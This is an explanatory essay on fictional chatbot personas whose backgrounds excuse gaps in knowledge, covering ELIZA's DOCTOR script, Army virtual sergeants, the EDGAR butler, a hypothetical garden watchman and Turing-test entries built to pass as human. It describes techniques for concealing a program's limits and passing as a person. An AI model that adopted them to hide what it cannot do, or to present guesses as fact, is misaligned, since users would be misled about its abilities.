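# Fictional personas that make a chatbot's knowledge gaps look natural

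## Limited-domain chatbots and the idea of a character who need not know

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Many chatbots are limited-domain assistants, which means their makers have prepared them for a bounded set of topics. A library's chatbot, for example, deals with loans and opening hours. But users can type whatever they like, and eventually someone asks a question the chatbot can't answer adequately. One old way to handle this is to give the chatbot a persona, a fictional identity with a name, a background and a manner of speaking. The designers choose a character whose ignorance looks natural, such as a child, a newcomer in her first week, or a therapist who would rather hear what the patient thinks. The cover story is the part of the persona that gives a reason for not knowing, for not answering or for asking questions instead.

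Most early language programs had narrow domains. Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, citing Daniel Crevier's history of AI, describes what Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed in the mid-1960s while trying to get computers to converse in English. Programs such as STUDENT, which solved algebra word problems, worked only within limited domains, and their makers had tied knowledge of the domain to the program's structure. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, reply fluently to almost anything, but the problem remains when a developer confines one to a topic or casts it as a character who should know less than the model does.

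A coverage gap is anything a user may ask that the chatbot cannot adequately answer. A library chatbot, for example, can face four kinds. A request for tax advice is outside its domain. A question about whether the library lends ukuleles is within its domain, but nobody wrote an answer. A third question may be phrased so oddly that the program cannot match it to anything, even though the answer may be in its files. The fourth kind is a question about the character, such as how old it is. Users rarely ask a nameless search box such questions, but they would expect "Marjorie from the front desk" to have an age.

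No single cover story suits all four. A newcomer in her first week could plausibly know nothing about ukuleles, but she would be expected to know her own age, and she would need a different excuse for failing to understand a simple English sentence.

### How the DOCTOR script turned statements into questions

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the first program to use this tactic and explains the reasoning behind it. The program, also called ELIZA, relied on a script, a separate list of rules that determined what sort of conversation it could keep up. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who gives little direction and mostly repeats the patient's own words back.

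The rules matched the words in a sentence without interpreting their meaning. The program scanned the user's message from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords; the largest dictionary at the time held about fifty. As it scanned, it swapped pronouns, changing "my" to "your". Keywords were ranked, and the program tried the templates for the highest-ranking one in the message. Using one template for "you" and "me", it split "It seems that you hate me" into four pieces, discarded the first, and put the third into a stock frame to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The same template would have worked with any other verb in place of "hate". When a template had several replies, the program used them in turn, so none repeated until all had been used.

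Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* prints the whole script as an appendix, so readers can apply the rules by hand and see how the program handles each kind of gap. "What is a carburettor" is outside the domain, and the keyword "what" leads to the reply "Why do you ask". A therapist might well have views on "What should I do about my mother". The script has none, but "my" outranks "what", so the reply is "Tell me more about your family". "Are you married" gets the reply "Why are you interested in whether I am married or not". "Computer" and "machine" rank highest, so any mention of either takes precedence over the rest of the sentence and produces a question such as "Do computers worry you". This ranking is sensible because the user might be about to say that the therapist is a computer.

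If no keyword turned up, the program fell back on "Please go on" or a similar remark. It also sometimes stored a sentence in which the user had said "my", and could return to it later when it had nothing else to use. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here, which she had mentioned at the beginning of the session. The question reads like the most perceptive line in the exchange, but the program produced it because the script had no rule for "Bullies".

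### Why a psychiatrist

People accept these replies from a therapist, though they would accept few of them from a librarian, because of what they think therapists are doing. Weizenbaum chose the role for this reason. He wrote that the psychiatric interview is one of the few kinds of two-person conversation in which one party is "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". In his example, a patient mentions having gone for a long boat ride, and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats". The patient supposes that the question has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum added that this supposition is the patient's, and that whether it is realistic is a separate matter. Choosing this role meant that the programmer didn't have to store any facts about the world in the script.

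He retold the story in later years with different details. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes the version he gave to the historian Pamela McCorduck, in which the psychiatrist asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco and no patient wonders how such a smart man could be ignorant of it. A passage quoted in *Eliza, Part 1* (2011) describes the same moment from the patient's point of view. The psychiatrist asks the patient what something reminds him of, and the patient, who has already decided that the words must make sense, admires the question as clever.

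Shrager doubts part of what McCorduck recorded. He argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, not as a caricature of a therapist or even as a chatbot. On this reading, DOCTOR was a demonstration whose reception Weizenbaum could not control. The dispute does not affect the boat ride argument, which comes from the 1966 paper rather than from anyone's memory.

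Weizenbaum could have chosen a character other than a psychiatrist. In a 1984 remark reproduced in Mental Floss' *'Please Tell Me Your Problem'*, he explained that he had wanted a conversation in which one party need not know everything, and that with ten more minutes' thought he might have "come up with a bartender". A psychiatrist who asks about boats may know all about them and have a reason for keeping quiet, whereas a bartender who asks probably just doesn't know much about boats, and nobody minds. A persona can therefore make ignorance look deliberate, or admit it and make it unremarkable. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that competed in Turing tests as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa, took the second approach. Each character is also expected to know certain things, so a chatbot playing a bartender would need to know what goes into a martini, while one playing a psychiatrist would not.

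Weizenbaum's evidence that the persona worked was anecdotal. He reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His 1967 sequel, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, added the story of his secretary, who knew it was a machine but, after typing a few sentences to it, asked him to leave the room. Neither story shows how much the persona contributed, because users were also given instructions. According to the 1967 paper, newcomers to DOCTOR were to imagine having a problem fit for a psychiatrist, pretend that a psychiatrist was there, and on no account step out of the part. When people did step out of it, the replies deteriorated quickly, so some of the persona's apparent success must have come from the instructions. Weizenbaum proposed experiments that might have separated the two effects, such as degrading the program's performance step by step to find the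 point at which users stopped believing in it, but as Shrager relates, he never used ELIZA for such research.

### Three things that have to go wrong

Before a gap embarrasses a chatbot, three things must happen. A user's message has to reach a gap. The user has to expect this particular speaker to know the answer and to give it. And the reply has to fail to account for the ignorance. Call the first probability *g*. Call the second *e*, counted only among messages that reach a gap, and the third *u*, counted only among gaps where the user did expect an answer. The chance that a message ends in ignorance that looks wrong for the speaker is then

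$$P = g \times e \times u$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. It is useful because different parts of a persona affect different factors.

Asking questions affects *g*. Whoever asks the questions controls which topic comes next, and a user who is busy answering is not raising an unrelated topic such as carburettors. DOCTOR's "Tell me more about your family" invites an answer that mentions a mother or a brother, and the script has those words tagged. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* observes that even an empty "please go on" nudged the user into typing another keyword. When Weizenbaum's daughters tried to trip the program up, ELIZA "kept referring everything back to us", Sharon Weizenbaum recalled in The Attic's *Joe and ELIZA*.

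The character's background affects *e* before any reply appears, by settling what a reasonable user would expect such a person to know. The wording of each reply affects *u*. An in-character reply responds to a question the chatbot cannot answer as the character would, and it has to connect that particular gap to the character's background. "Why do you ask" does this for a therapist but would merely sound rude coming from a museum apprentice.

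Suppose a railway museum compares two versions of its chatbot. One has no character and replies "Please rephrase your question" whenever it doesn't know the answer. The other plays an apprentice in her first week who asks visitors about their own train journeys.

| Invented figures | No character | Apprentice |
|---|---|---|
| Message reaches a gap (*g*) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| User expects this speaker to know (*e*) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
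| Reply fails to account for the ignorance (*u*) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.216 | 0.04 |

The version without a character visibly fails on about 22 messages in a hundred, and the apprentice on about 4. Each change has a modest effect alone (halving *e* would only have brought 22 down to 11), but the reductions multiply. If messages were independent, the chance of at least one visible failure in a ten-message conversation would be about 91 per cent without the character and about 34 per cent with her.

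They are not really independent. Weizenbaum thought that a listener protects a good first impression by inventing reasons for odd replies, and that an odd reply may even raise the speaker's standing for a while. When the excuses become too large or start to contradict one another, the image can collapse at once: "He is not, after all, as smart as I thought he was". In the formula, *u* may stay low for a long time and then jump, and listeners do not receive the tenth "Why do you ask" as they did the first.

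The apprentice persona also creates new knowledge gaps. Operators of public installations found that characters attract personal questions, and everyone expects a person to know her own age. Suppose the apprentice gets ten extra questions about herself for every hundred messages, her makers prepared no answers to them, and half of her replies fail to explain why she doesn't know. That adds 5 visible failures to the original 4, so more than half of her failures now come from gaps the persona created. Even before the personal questions, 20 of the hundred messages still ask for something she cannot supply, such as the date the locomotive was built, and making her ignorance look natural doesn't answer them.

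### Neither a friendly tone nor a plain refusal

*Building Better AI Agents* (Sun, Zhan and Such, 2024) distinguishes a persona, which is one consistent identity such as Sherlock Holmes, from traits such as bravery and cleverness, which Holmes shares with Hermione Granger. People often use "persona" more loosely, to mean a tone of voice. One of the paper's examples is Dom, the pizza chain Domino's virtual ordering assistant, whose character is friendly and efficient. Friendliness may make a failure more pleasant, but neither trait explains why Dom would not know something, and efficiency if anything raises the expectation that he would. Sun and colleagues also argue that a character needs knowledge that matches its role, so a chatbot playing an ophthalmologist must be able to handle complex questions about eye disease. A designer who uses a cover story instead starts with a small, fixed body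 of knowledge and looks for a character who fits it.

The 1967 paper contains a good example of such a fit that involves no trickery. Weizenbaum imagined a script playing the first interviewer at a hospital, whose whole job is to ask questions. The interviewer knows just enough medicine to work out where a patient should go, then hands over to a more specialised script.

A plain refusal states the system's real limit and gives no fictional reason. "I only have information about loans and opening hours" fully explains the ignorance, so it may lower *u* as much as any in-character reply does. The two kinds of reply differ in the reason they give the user and in what he can do with it. They can also overlap, as when DOCTOR responds to a handful of foreign-language keywords with "I am sorry, I speak only English", which is both in character and true.

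The success of DOCTOR worried Weizenbaum, so he moved toward the plain refusal. In a passage of the 1966 paper that Shrager quotes, he wrote that ELIZA showed how easily a program creates an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgment that deserves belief, and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there." A year later he conceded that DOCTOR kept the illusion going by concealing its own misunderstandings. People sometimes do the same out of politeness, he wrote, but "we cannot afford to elevate" the practice into a universal strategy.

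The newer script in that paper did arithmetic and geometry, and its stock response to input it couldn't interpret was "I didn't understand you". In the printed session, the user has taught it a few German phrases and asks in German for the value of *x* squared, but types "is" instead of "ist". When the program prints its stock response, the user notices the mistake, apologises, retypes the question and gets the answer, 900. DOCTOR's "Please go on" would have given him no reason to look for a typing error.

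## How in-character replies are written and chosen, and how raters judge them

DOCTOR needed few stock replies because a therapist can say "Please go on" after almost anything, but most characters need more. A soldier might reasonably refuse to discuss troop movements, but if he refuses to discuss the weather in the same words, he sounds like a machine that has picked the wrong line. The writer has to prepare several excuses and find a way to match them to questions. In the 2000s, researchers at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies did this for two virtual sergeants, with US Army sponsorship, and had people rate the replies. A group in Lisbon later built a virtual butler in a similar way.

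*Practical Language Processing for Virtual Humans* (Leuski and Traum, 2010) describes the software behind both sergeants. The software looks for an appropriate answer, whereas an ordinary question-answering system looks for the most relevant one. In the paper's example, a player questions the guests at a house after a murder, and a guest's evasive or misleading reply suits the scene even if it tells the player nothing useful. A character knows only what the scriptwriter puts in its lines and has to "deflect all other questions". Raters judged the sergeants' replies on appropriateness, so their scores measure how well a reply suited the question, not whether it helped the person who asked.

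### Eight excuses for one sergeant

SGT Blackwell is a life-sized animated soldier on a transparent screen, who later spent several months in a New York museum. The user plays a reporter and interviews him about his role in the Army and the technology that produced him. A speech recogniser turns each question into text, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) picks one of his recorded clips. Fifty-five of the clips give real information. For all other questions, the first version picked at random from 17 off-topic lines.

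Patel, Leuski and Traum (2006), in *Dealing with Out of Domain Questions in Virtual Characters*, noticed that the pool often contained a good excuse that the random choice had missed. The sergeant answered "Where are you going next?" with "Yes", and "What color are my eyes?" with a remark about not being at liberty to discuss it, when the raters would have preferred "You might want to put that one to a real human." The researchers therefore divided the off-topic lines into eight classes, according to why the sergeant has no answer.

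| Class | When it applies | One of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Don't understand | The question makes no sense as received | "Sorry, I can't hear you." |
| Out of domain | It lies outside his topics, such as where the bathroom is | "Sorry. That's outside my AO." |
| Unknown | It belongs to his topics but has no prepared answer | "I would like to know that too." |
| Restriction | He could legitimately refuse, as with his opinion of the new uniform | "That's classified." |
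| Pass | Someone else in the Army should answer, as with when he will become a major | "You'll have to talk to the PAO on that one." |
| Leave to human | It concerns human characteristics, such as his weight | "You might want to put that one to a real human." |
| Negative | "No" will do, as with whether he has a wife | "Negative, sir." |
| Positive | "Yes" will do, as with whether he likes the army | "Roger." |

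AO stands for "area of operations" and PAO for "public affairs officer". Of the gaps a library chatbot faces, questions within its domain that nobody prepared for get the most detailed treatment here. The sergeant has separate lines for not knowing the answer, not being allowed to give it, and having to refer the reporter to someone else. The last two reasons fit an army character because people already believe that soldiers keep secrets and that press officers handle the press.

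"Leave to human" drops any claim that the sergeant is a person. The "Negative" and "Positive" lines fill the gap with an invented fact instead of excusing it. This is harmless when the question is whether a fictional man has a wife, but a canned "Roger" in reply to a yes-or-no question about the real Army would be a guess presented as fact.

An excuse can easily clash with the character, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The sample question for the "Unknown" class is "What does AO mean?" and the reply is "I would like to know that too." Any soldier would know what AO means, and this one uses the abbreviation himself when a question falls outside his topics.

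### How the program picks a reply

The classifier treats questions and answers as if they belonged to two different languages. It stores sample questions, each linked to an answer, and uses these pairs much as a translation program uses texts that exist in both English and Chinese. Given a new question *Q* made up of the words *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, it estimates how likely each word *a* is to appear in a good answer:

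$$P(a \mid Q) = \frac{\sum_s \pi_{A_s}(a)\prod_i \pi_{Q_s}(q_i)}{\sum_s \prod_i \pi_{Q_s}(q_i)}$$

Here *s* runs over the stored pairs, π_Q measures how common a word is in the stored question, and π_A measures how common a word is in the stored answer. Both include a small allowance for words that do not occur there, so that one unfamiliar word does not make the whole product zero. The product is large when a stored question resembles the new one, so the formula gives a weighted average of the stored answers' word frequencies in which answers to similar questions count most. The program then compares this prediction with the word frequencies of each recorded answer and plays the closest match.

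On Blackwell's data, Leuski and Traum found that the method's first choice of reply was right 62 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for a standard text classifier. Raters gave similar marks to replies based on the speech recogniser's text and replies based on a human transcript, until the recogniser was making about 60 errors per hundred words.

Patel and colleagues tried three ways of adding the eight classes of excuse. The first was a single classifier with 63 categories, made up of the 55 content answers and the eight classes of excuse. The second kept the original classifier, which grouped all off-topic questions together, and added another to sort those questions into the eight classes. The third used one classifier to decide whether a question was on-topic, a second to choose among the content answers for on-topic questions, and a third to choose among the excuses for off-topic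 ones. They trained the classifiers on 1,000 on-topic and 300 off-topic questions.

To compare the designs, the researchers asked each one 150 new questions, 100 on-topic and 50 off-topic. Three raters scored every reply from 1 (unrelated to the question) to 6 (a fluent answer to it). Their scores were largely consistent.

| Average mark (1 to 6) | Original, random excuse | One classifier | Two classifiers | Three classifiers |
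|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on-topic questions | 4.58 | 4.44 | 4.65 | 5.14 |
| 50 off-topic questions | 2.59 | 2.77 | 3.17 | 3.62 |
| All 150 | 3.92 | 3.89 | 4.16 | 4.63 |

With three classifiers, the overall mark rose by 0.71. Off-topic questions made up a third of the test, and their mark rose by 1.03, which contributed about 0.34 to the overall rise. The mark for on-topic questions, the other two thirds, rose by 0.56, which contributed about 0.37. Slightly less than half of the improvement therefore came from better excuses, and the rest from better answers to questions the sergeant could already handle.

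The two-classifier design gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of matching the excuse, because it changed only how off-topic questions were handled. The off-topic mark rose by 0.58, while the on-topic mark hardly moved. The improvement required no new writing, since the lines in the eight classes add up to the original 17.

Even the best off-topic average is modest. Raters gave a 3 to a reply that partly addressed the question with little or no coherence, and a 4 to one that seemed to address a different question. The scale may have been unfair to excuses such as "That's classified", which could not earn the top mark because it required a reply that "answers the question".

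The 3.62 average also mixes the sergeant's excuses with content answers to off-topic questions. In the design with three classifiers, 13 per cent of all classifications led to such an answer, compared with 7 per cent in the original. With 150 questions in total, 13 per cent is about 20 of the 50 off-topic ones. The average for the excuses alone could be higher or lower than 3.62, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

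### SGT Star and the order of excuses

The same laboratory built SGT Star for the Army's recruiting command, which took him to conventions, where a trained handler talked with him in front of a crowd. Because the handlers knew his topics, they seldom asked about anything else, and most failures came from speech recognition or too few sample questions. When the best answer scored below a threshold, the program played an off-topic line instead.

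At his first outing, in October 2007, about four fifths of his on-topic replies got the top mark of 5 for coherence, but about four fifths of the off-topic lines he used when he had no answer got between 1 and 2. In *Semi-formal Evaluation of Conversational Characters*, Artstein, Gandhe and colleagues (2009) attributed the low marks partly to lines that the writers had tied to particular questions. For instance, "So do you have a girlfriend?" led to "ha ha, you're a bad man". Such lines came up often and scored worse than "I didn't hear that, could you repeat the question?", which has no personality.

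*Coherence of Off-Topic Responses for a Virtual Character* (Artstein, Cannon and colleagues, 2008) describes the redesign. Nearly every failure came from the sergeant mishearing or misunderstanding, so sorting questions by subject would not have helped much. The team wrote ten lines for each of three classes of reply, plus seven suggested questions, and planned to use them in a fixed order. After the first failure, the sergeant says he didn't hear ("I didn't copy that. Could you repeat that?"). After a second in a row, he implies that he didn't understand ("Sometimes I think you're just testing me"). After a third, he moves on ("Uh, next question") and immediately suggests something he can answer ("Hey why don't you ask me about my badges?").

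The order of the replies is a simple way to help identify why a question failed. Repeating the question helps if the microphone was at fault but not if the program has no answer, so a second failure suggests that the program has none. By the third failure, the sergeant is no longer trying to get the question answered and is steering the handler toward his prepared topics.

An installation problem kept the team from using this order at the next convention, in June 2008, so the software chose among the new off-topic lines at random. The sergeant gave 2,095 responses there. Judges rated 1,517 of them from 1 to 5, and the software automatically gave the other 578 a 5 because the handler had used the exact wording of a stored question. Off-topic lines averaged 2.01 and suggested questions averaged 4.28.

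That gap exaggerates the value of a suggestion, because the suggested questions always came directly after another of the sergeant's own lines and never had to fit anything the handler had just said. The suggestions are still useful in practice, since a handler who takes one up asks a question that has an answer.

The judges also disagreed about the off-topic lines. Artstein and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. It was 0.83 for on-topic replies, but only 0.02 for off-topic lines and 0.08 for suggested questions. Judges can tell whether an answer about Army careers fits a question on that subject, but they had no shared idea of how well "You know, sometimes you ask a lot of questions" fits anything. The average of 2.01 gives a rough idea of how the off-topic lines did, but such scores are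 too unreliable for choosing one line over another.

The planned order finally ran in October 2008, with the same lines as in June. The follow-up paper renamed the first two classes "clarify" and "stall".

| Average mark (1 to 5) | June 2008, random order | October 2008, planned order |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify ("didn't hear") | 2.21 | 3.69 |
| Stall ("didn't understand") | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| Move on | 2.16 | 2.94 |

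All three classes improved, although the wording had not changed. The planned order may be the reason, but Artstein and colleagues had also revised the raters' instructions between the two conventions, so they could not separate the effects. Agreement on the off-topic lines was slightly better this time but still low, with an alpha of 0.22.

The stalling lines got the lowest average on both occasions, though they include the most characterful writing in the set, such as "Aw this feels too much like school. I didn't study last night." Their place in the order can't fully explain the low marks, because in June there was no order. A more likely reason is that they leave the handler with nothing to do next, whereas the handler knows how to respond to a less charming line like "Could you say it again?"

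### EDGAR changes the subject

EDGAR is a virtual butler who answers tourists' questions about Monserrate, a palace in Portugal, in Portuguese, English or Spanish. Fialho, Coheur and colleagues (2013), in *Meet EDGAR, a tutoring agent at MONSERRATE*, gave him 152 sets of questions and answers. The software generates more versions of each question by swapping in words that should lead to the same reply. "Palace" and "castle" count as equivalent because tourists use both. So do "wife" and "girlfriend", because every personal question containing either gets the same answer, "I do not want to talk about my private life." This reply suits a butler, whose job involves discretion, but would seem unfriendly from a tour guide.

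If nothing in this store matches well enough, the program tries a separate set of chatbot rules for compliments, cinema and slang. It handles slang only in typed input, because a speech recogniser with rude words in its vocabulary might mistake part of an innocent question for one. The butler would then respond as if to an insult.

When the rules fail as well, or the recogniser has no confidence in what it heard, EDGAR returns to his subject in three steps:

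1. He says that he didn't understand.
2. The next time, he says so again and suggests a question, which the program draws from those he has answers to.
3. The third time, he announces "let me talk about MONSERRATE" and recites a randomly chosen piece of what he knows.

By the third step, EDGAR has taken over the conversation and answers a question the tourist never asked. SGT Star only suggests a question and leaves the handler to ask it. EDGAR's approach guarantees that his next line contains something true about the palace, but it ignores the tourist.

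The butler probably needed these steps often. Given hand-made transcripts of 1,086 spoken questions and remarks, the program was right in 92 per cent of the answers it gave (a precision of 0.92) and correctly answered 60 per cent of what it should have (a recall of 0.60). With the real speech recogniser, which made about 70 errors per hundred words, precision fell to 0.71 and recall to 0.32. Fialho and colleagues did not score the three steps themselves, but they report that visitors were delighted when the butler had an answer to something off the subject. Asked whether he likes soccer, he says he would rather have tea and read a good crime novel. Such a reply is quick to write and fits the character, though it gives no information about soccer.

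### Designing a character for a botanical garden

Suppose a small botanical garden wants a chatbot that covers opening hours, tickets, directions between its four glasshouses, the café and toilets, the rules about dogs and picnics, and the stories of ten well-known plants. The chatbot has no information about the garden's other plants, of which there are about two thousand, or about events, what is in flower this week, or how to look after plants at home.

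The character should therefore know the buildings well but know little about the plants. A night watchman named Walter would work. He locks the doors and enforces the rules, so he knows the hours, the routes and the rules. He has picked up the stories of the ten plants he walks past every night, but he has never seen the garden by day.

| A visitor writes | Kind of gap | Walter's reply |
|---|---|---|
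| "Which bus goes to the airport?" | Outside the domain | "I cycle home, so I never learned the buses. There's a timetable at the stop by the gate." |
| "Is the blue poppy out yet?" | Within the domain, no answer prepared | "I only see that bed by torchlight. The gardeners put up a list of what's in flower at the entrance." |
| "glasshse 2 pram way in??" | Wording the program can't match | "Sorry, I didn't follow that. Could you put it another way?" |
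| "How old are you?" | About the character | "Sixty-three. I was a baker before this, so I was used to the hours." |

The replies about the bus and the poppy give a reason that fits Walter's character and then tell the visitor where to look. The directions matter more than the reason, and they have to be true, so there must really be a list at the entrance. The reply to the garbled question uses no cover story because the chatbot does know the way into the second glasshouse, and a joke about torchlight would discourage the visitor from asking again. The reply to the question about Walter's age answers it directly.

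Like the museum apprentice, Walter will get questions about himself, such as why a night watchman is awake at noon or whether he has ever seen a ghost. His author should write a dozen answers to these in advance, along with several versions of the torchlight excuse. After two failures in a row, Walter could do as EDGAR does and suggest a question from his list, such as which glasshouse stays warmest at night.

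Some messages should be answered out of character. If a parent writes that a child has just eaten a berry from one of the beds, the reply should leave out Walter's torch and say plainly that the chatbot cannot identify the berry and that the parent should ring the emergency services.

With the same files, the garden's head gardener would make the chatbot's knowledge gaps look less natural than Walter does, though she seems the obvious choice for a chatbot about a garden. Suppose 20 messages in a hundred reach a gap and 12 of those concern plants. Visitors might expect Walter to know the answer to 3 of the 12, but they would expect the head gardener to know all of them. The other 8 gaps would be about equally awkward for both. A soldier can plead secrecy and a butler discretion, but visitors wouldn't accept any excuse from a head gardener who can't say whether the blue poppy is out. She would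 look bad at her job even if her replies were as warm and well written as Walter's.

### The missing comparison with a plain refusal

None of the three projects tested whether an excuse like Walter's works better than admitting the limit. Researchers changed how SGT Blackwell's program chose among his lines, changed SGT Star's lines and then their order, and counted EDGAR's correct answers. No project gave a second group of users or raters the same character with a plain refusal in place of the in-character reply. Blackwell's lines did include a plain refusal, "I don't have that information", but Patel and colleagues reported averages for whole systems, so it can't be compared with "That's classified". The people who rated the sergeants were also judging other people's conversations, so their ratings did not measure whether a user who wanted the answer would have been satisfied.

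Later research has studied plain refusals. *Saying No is An Art* (2020) argues that stock replies such as "I'm not sure about that" are dull and leave users feeling unheard, and it proposes generating replies that take up the user's words. For example, when a user asks a flight-booking assistant to let them talk to India's prime minister, it replies that it is not sure how the user can do that. The reply shows that the request was received, without using a character or a fictional reason. Some of what makes an in-character reply pleasant may come from matching the user's request in this way rather than from the fiction. In *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024), Wester and colleagues compared four ways for a language model to turn down a request. Brief denials without a reason frustrated people most, and people responded better to replies that diverted them to something else, which fits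 the high marks for SGT Star's suggested questions.

The largest of these experiments tested whether people are more satisfied with a refusal when it comes with a reason. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with replies that were correct, false or a refusal. Some participants saw only "I'm unable to answer that question." Others also saw a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted. When 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale of 1 to 5. When 4 were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

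A cover story is also a reason, so it may well lose its effect in the same way. Visitors would reach Walter's gaps at about the rate participants met refusals, which was four in 18. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, and this is more discouraging for any kind of excuse. The experiment didn't test a system with a character, so its results don't show whether "I only see that bed by torchlight" would have scored above or below 1.91.

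*Exploring Humor as a Repair Strategy during Communication Breakdowns with Voice Assistants* (Clausen, Kyhn and colleagues, 2023) compared replies with and without a personality after the same failure. Thirty people, mostly Danish computer science students, asked an Amazon Alexa speaker to play music and podcasts. A hidden researcher controlled the speaker (a Wizard-of-Oz study) and made it fail to hear two of every four requests. Each participant heard five personalities. The neutral one just asked for the request again, while the other four added a joke that was friendly, self-flattering, insulting or at the speaker's own expense.

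Average satisfaction with the assistant's handling of the error was 4.32 out of 5 for the neutral version, 3.32 for the insulting one and 2.95 for the self-mocking one. The friendly and self-flattering versions did not differ significantly from neutral, though with 30 participants a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Participants also rated the self-mocking assistant as less intelligent than the neutral one (2.95 versus 4.07). This is a reason for caution about having a character joke about its own ignorance, as SGT Star does when he says he didn't study last night.

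Still, the humorous replies didn't test a cover story, because none of the personalities had a background that explained why it might not have heard. Every failure was a mishearing that went away when the participant repeated the request. Several participants also complained that the humorous replies were too long, so brevity may account for part of the neutral version's lead. Walter's reply about the blue poppy is also longer than "I don't know whether it's in flower". A fair test would include the same pointer to the list at the entrance in both replies and make them about the same length, so that the torchlight was the only real difference.

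## Turing-test contests: characters built to pass as people

Unlike the sergeants' raters, contest judges talk to the program themselves and try to catch it out. The contests are based on a 1950 proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to work out which is which. Turing also predicted that by 2000 the average judge would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. Contest organisers later treated this as a pass mark, so a program "passed" if it fooled 30 per cent of its judges. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure was a separate prediction and never part of the test.

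Organisers have used two formats. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine and decides which is the person, so a machine indistinguishable from a human would be chosen half the time. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Judges also mistake some real people for machines, so a program's score in this format should be compared with the score real people get rather than with 50%.

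In these contests, a program scores when a judge mistakes it for a person, so contestants looked for characters whose failures would seem human.

### PARRY, the patient who need not answer

Kenneth Colby's PARRY, which simulated a paranoid patient, faced a test of this kind well before the first contest. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996) describes it as more elaborate than DOCTOR. One part of the program tried to work out what the interviewer meant, and another assessed the state of the interview and chose a response. PARRY kept track of the conversation and of its own mood, so a provocation made it angry and changed its later replies. In a sample interview, the doctor asks the patient, 28-year-old Pat Smith, to say more about the people who get on his nerves. Pat asks whether the doctor knows anything about bookies, then complains about one who didn't pay him. PARRY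 kept the initiative by bringing up its own life, rather than by asking about the other person's as DOCTOR did.

Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, reports that psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart. The usual explanation is that paranoid patients often ignore a question or change the subject abruptly. Psychiatrists know this, so they may have been more willing than other judges to excuse a reply that missed the point.

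Weizenbaum answered with a parody, announcing a model of an autistic child that responded to nothing and could therefore run on "a plain typewriter not connected to a computer at all". If a character's condition excuses every possible reply, no reply can count as a failure, and even a perfect match with the character shows nothing about the program. PARRY could do a little more than Weizenbaum's model, since it could give its name and age and tell its story about the bookie.

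### Whimsy, Shakespeare and a night cleaner

Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment in New York, set up a prize for the first program to pass a Turing test. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. The organisers knew that no program could pass as a person in open conversation, so they limited each one to a single topic and barred the judges from "trickery or guile". Ten judges talked with six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. They ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people.

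The two people ranked highest on average. But five of the ten judges classified Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", as human, and it won the prize. Two judges mistook Colby's new entry, which discussed troubled relationships, for a person, and one judge did the same with a program that talked like a seven-year-old.

Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, objected that whimsy is a style, not a topic. When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, Weintraub's program produced a saying about the weather, repeated some of the judge's own words with the pronouns swapped, and groaned. This would have been a failure for the program whose topic was burgundy wines, but it fit a program labeled as whimsical. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to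 see whether the program repeated it, and then asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both.

Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding it. He criticised the contest for rewarding a choice of character that no permitted question could expose. He argued that a useful technology prize needs a clear purpose and a task slightly beyond current engineering, such as the one the Kremer prize set for human-powered flight. He also found a flaw in the scoring. The judges knew that at least two of their partners were human, and equipment failures had left exactly two, so any judge who mistook a person for a machine also had to mistake a machine for a person. Robert Epstein, who organised the event, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

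Three judges also mistook a human, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. Her topic was Shakespeare, and at least one judge chose "computer" because they thought no human would know that much about him. A program can evidently lose by knowing too much, although none of the 1991 programs knew enough for that to happen.

The organisers dropped the topic restrictions in 1995, and the programs did considerably worse. According to Hutchens, the judges that year all came from the computer industry and knew how to trip up a program. Thomas Whalen, who had won in 1994, tried to use a character to limit the conversation instead. Hutchens quotes Whalen's description of a cleaner who read no newspapers because he was "only marginally literate" and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. Whalen also gave the cleaner a story about a boss who suspected him of stealing a radio, and hoped the judges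 would ask about it.

In one transcript, a judge asks the cleaner where he does his cleaning, and he replies "What do you mean?" Asked whose office he cleans, he says "What?" When the judge tries "where do you work?", he names the university and the building. The program had the answer but failed to recognise the first two wordings. Working nights explains why the cleaner hasn't seen a television programme, but not why he has trouble saying where he cleans.

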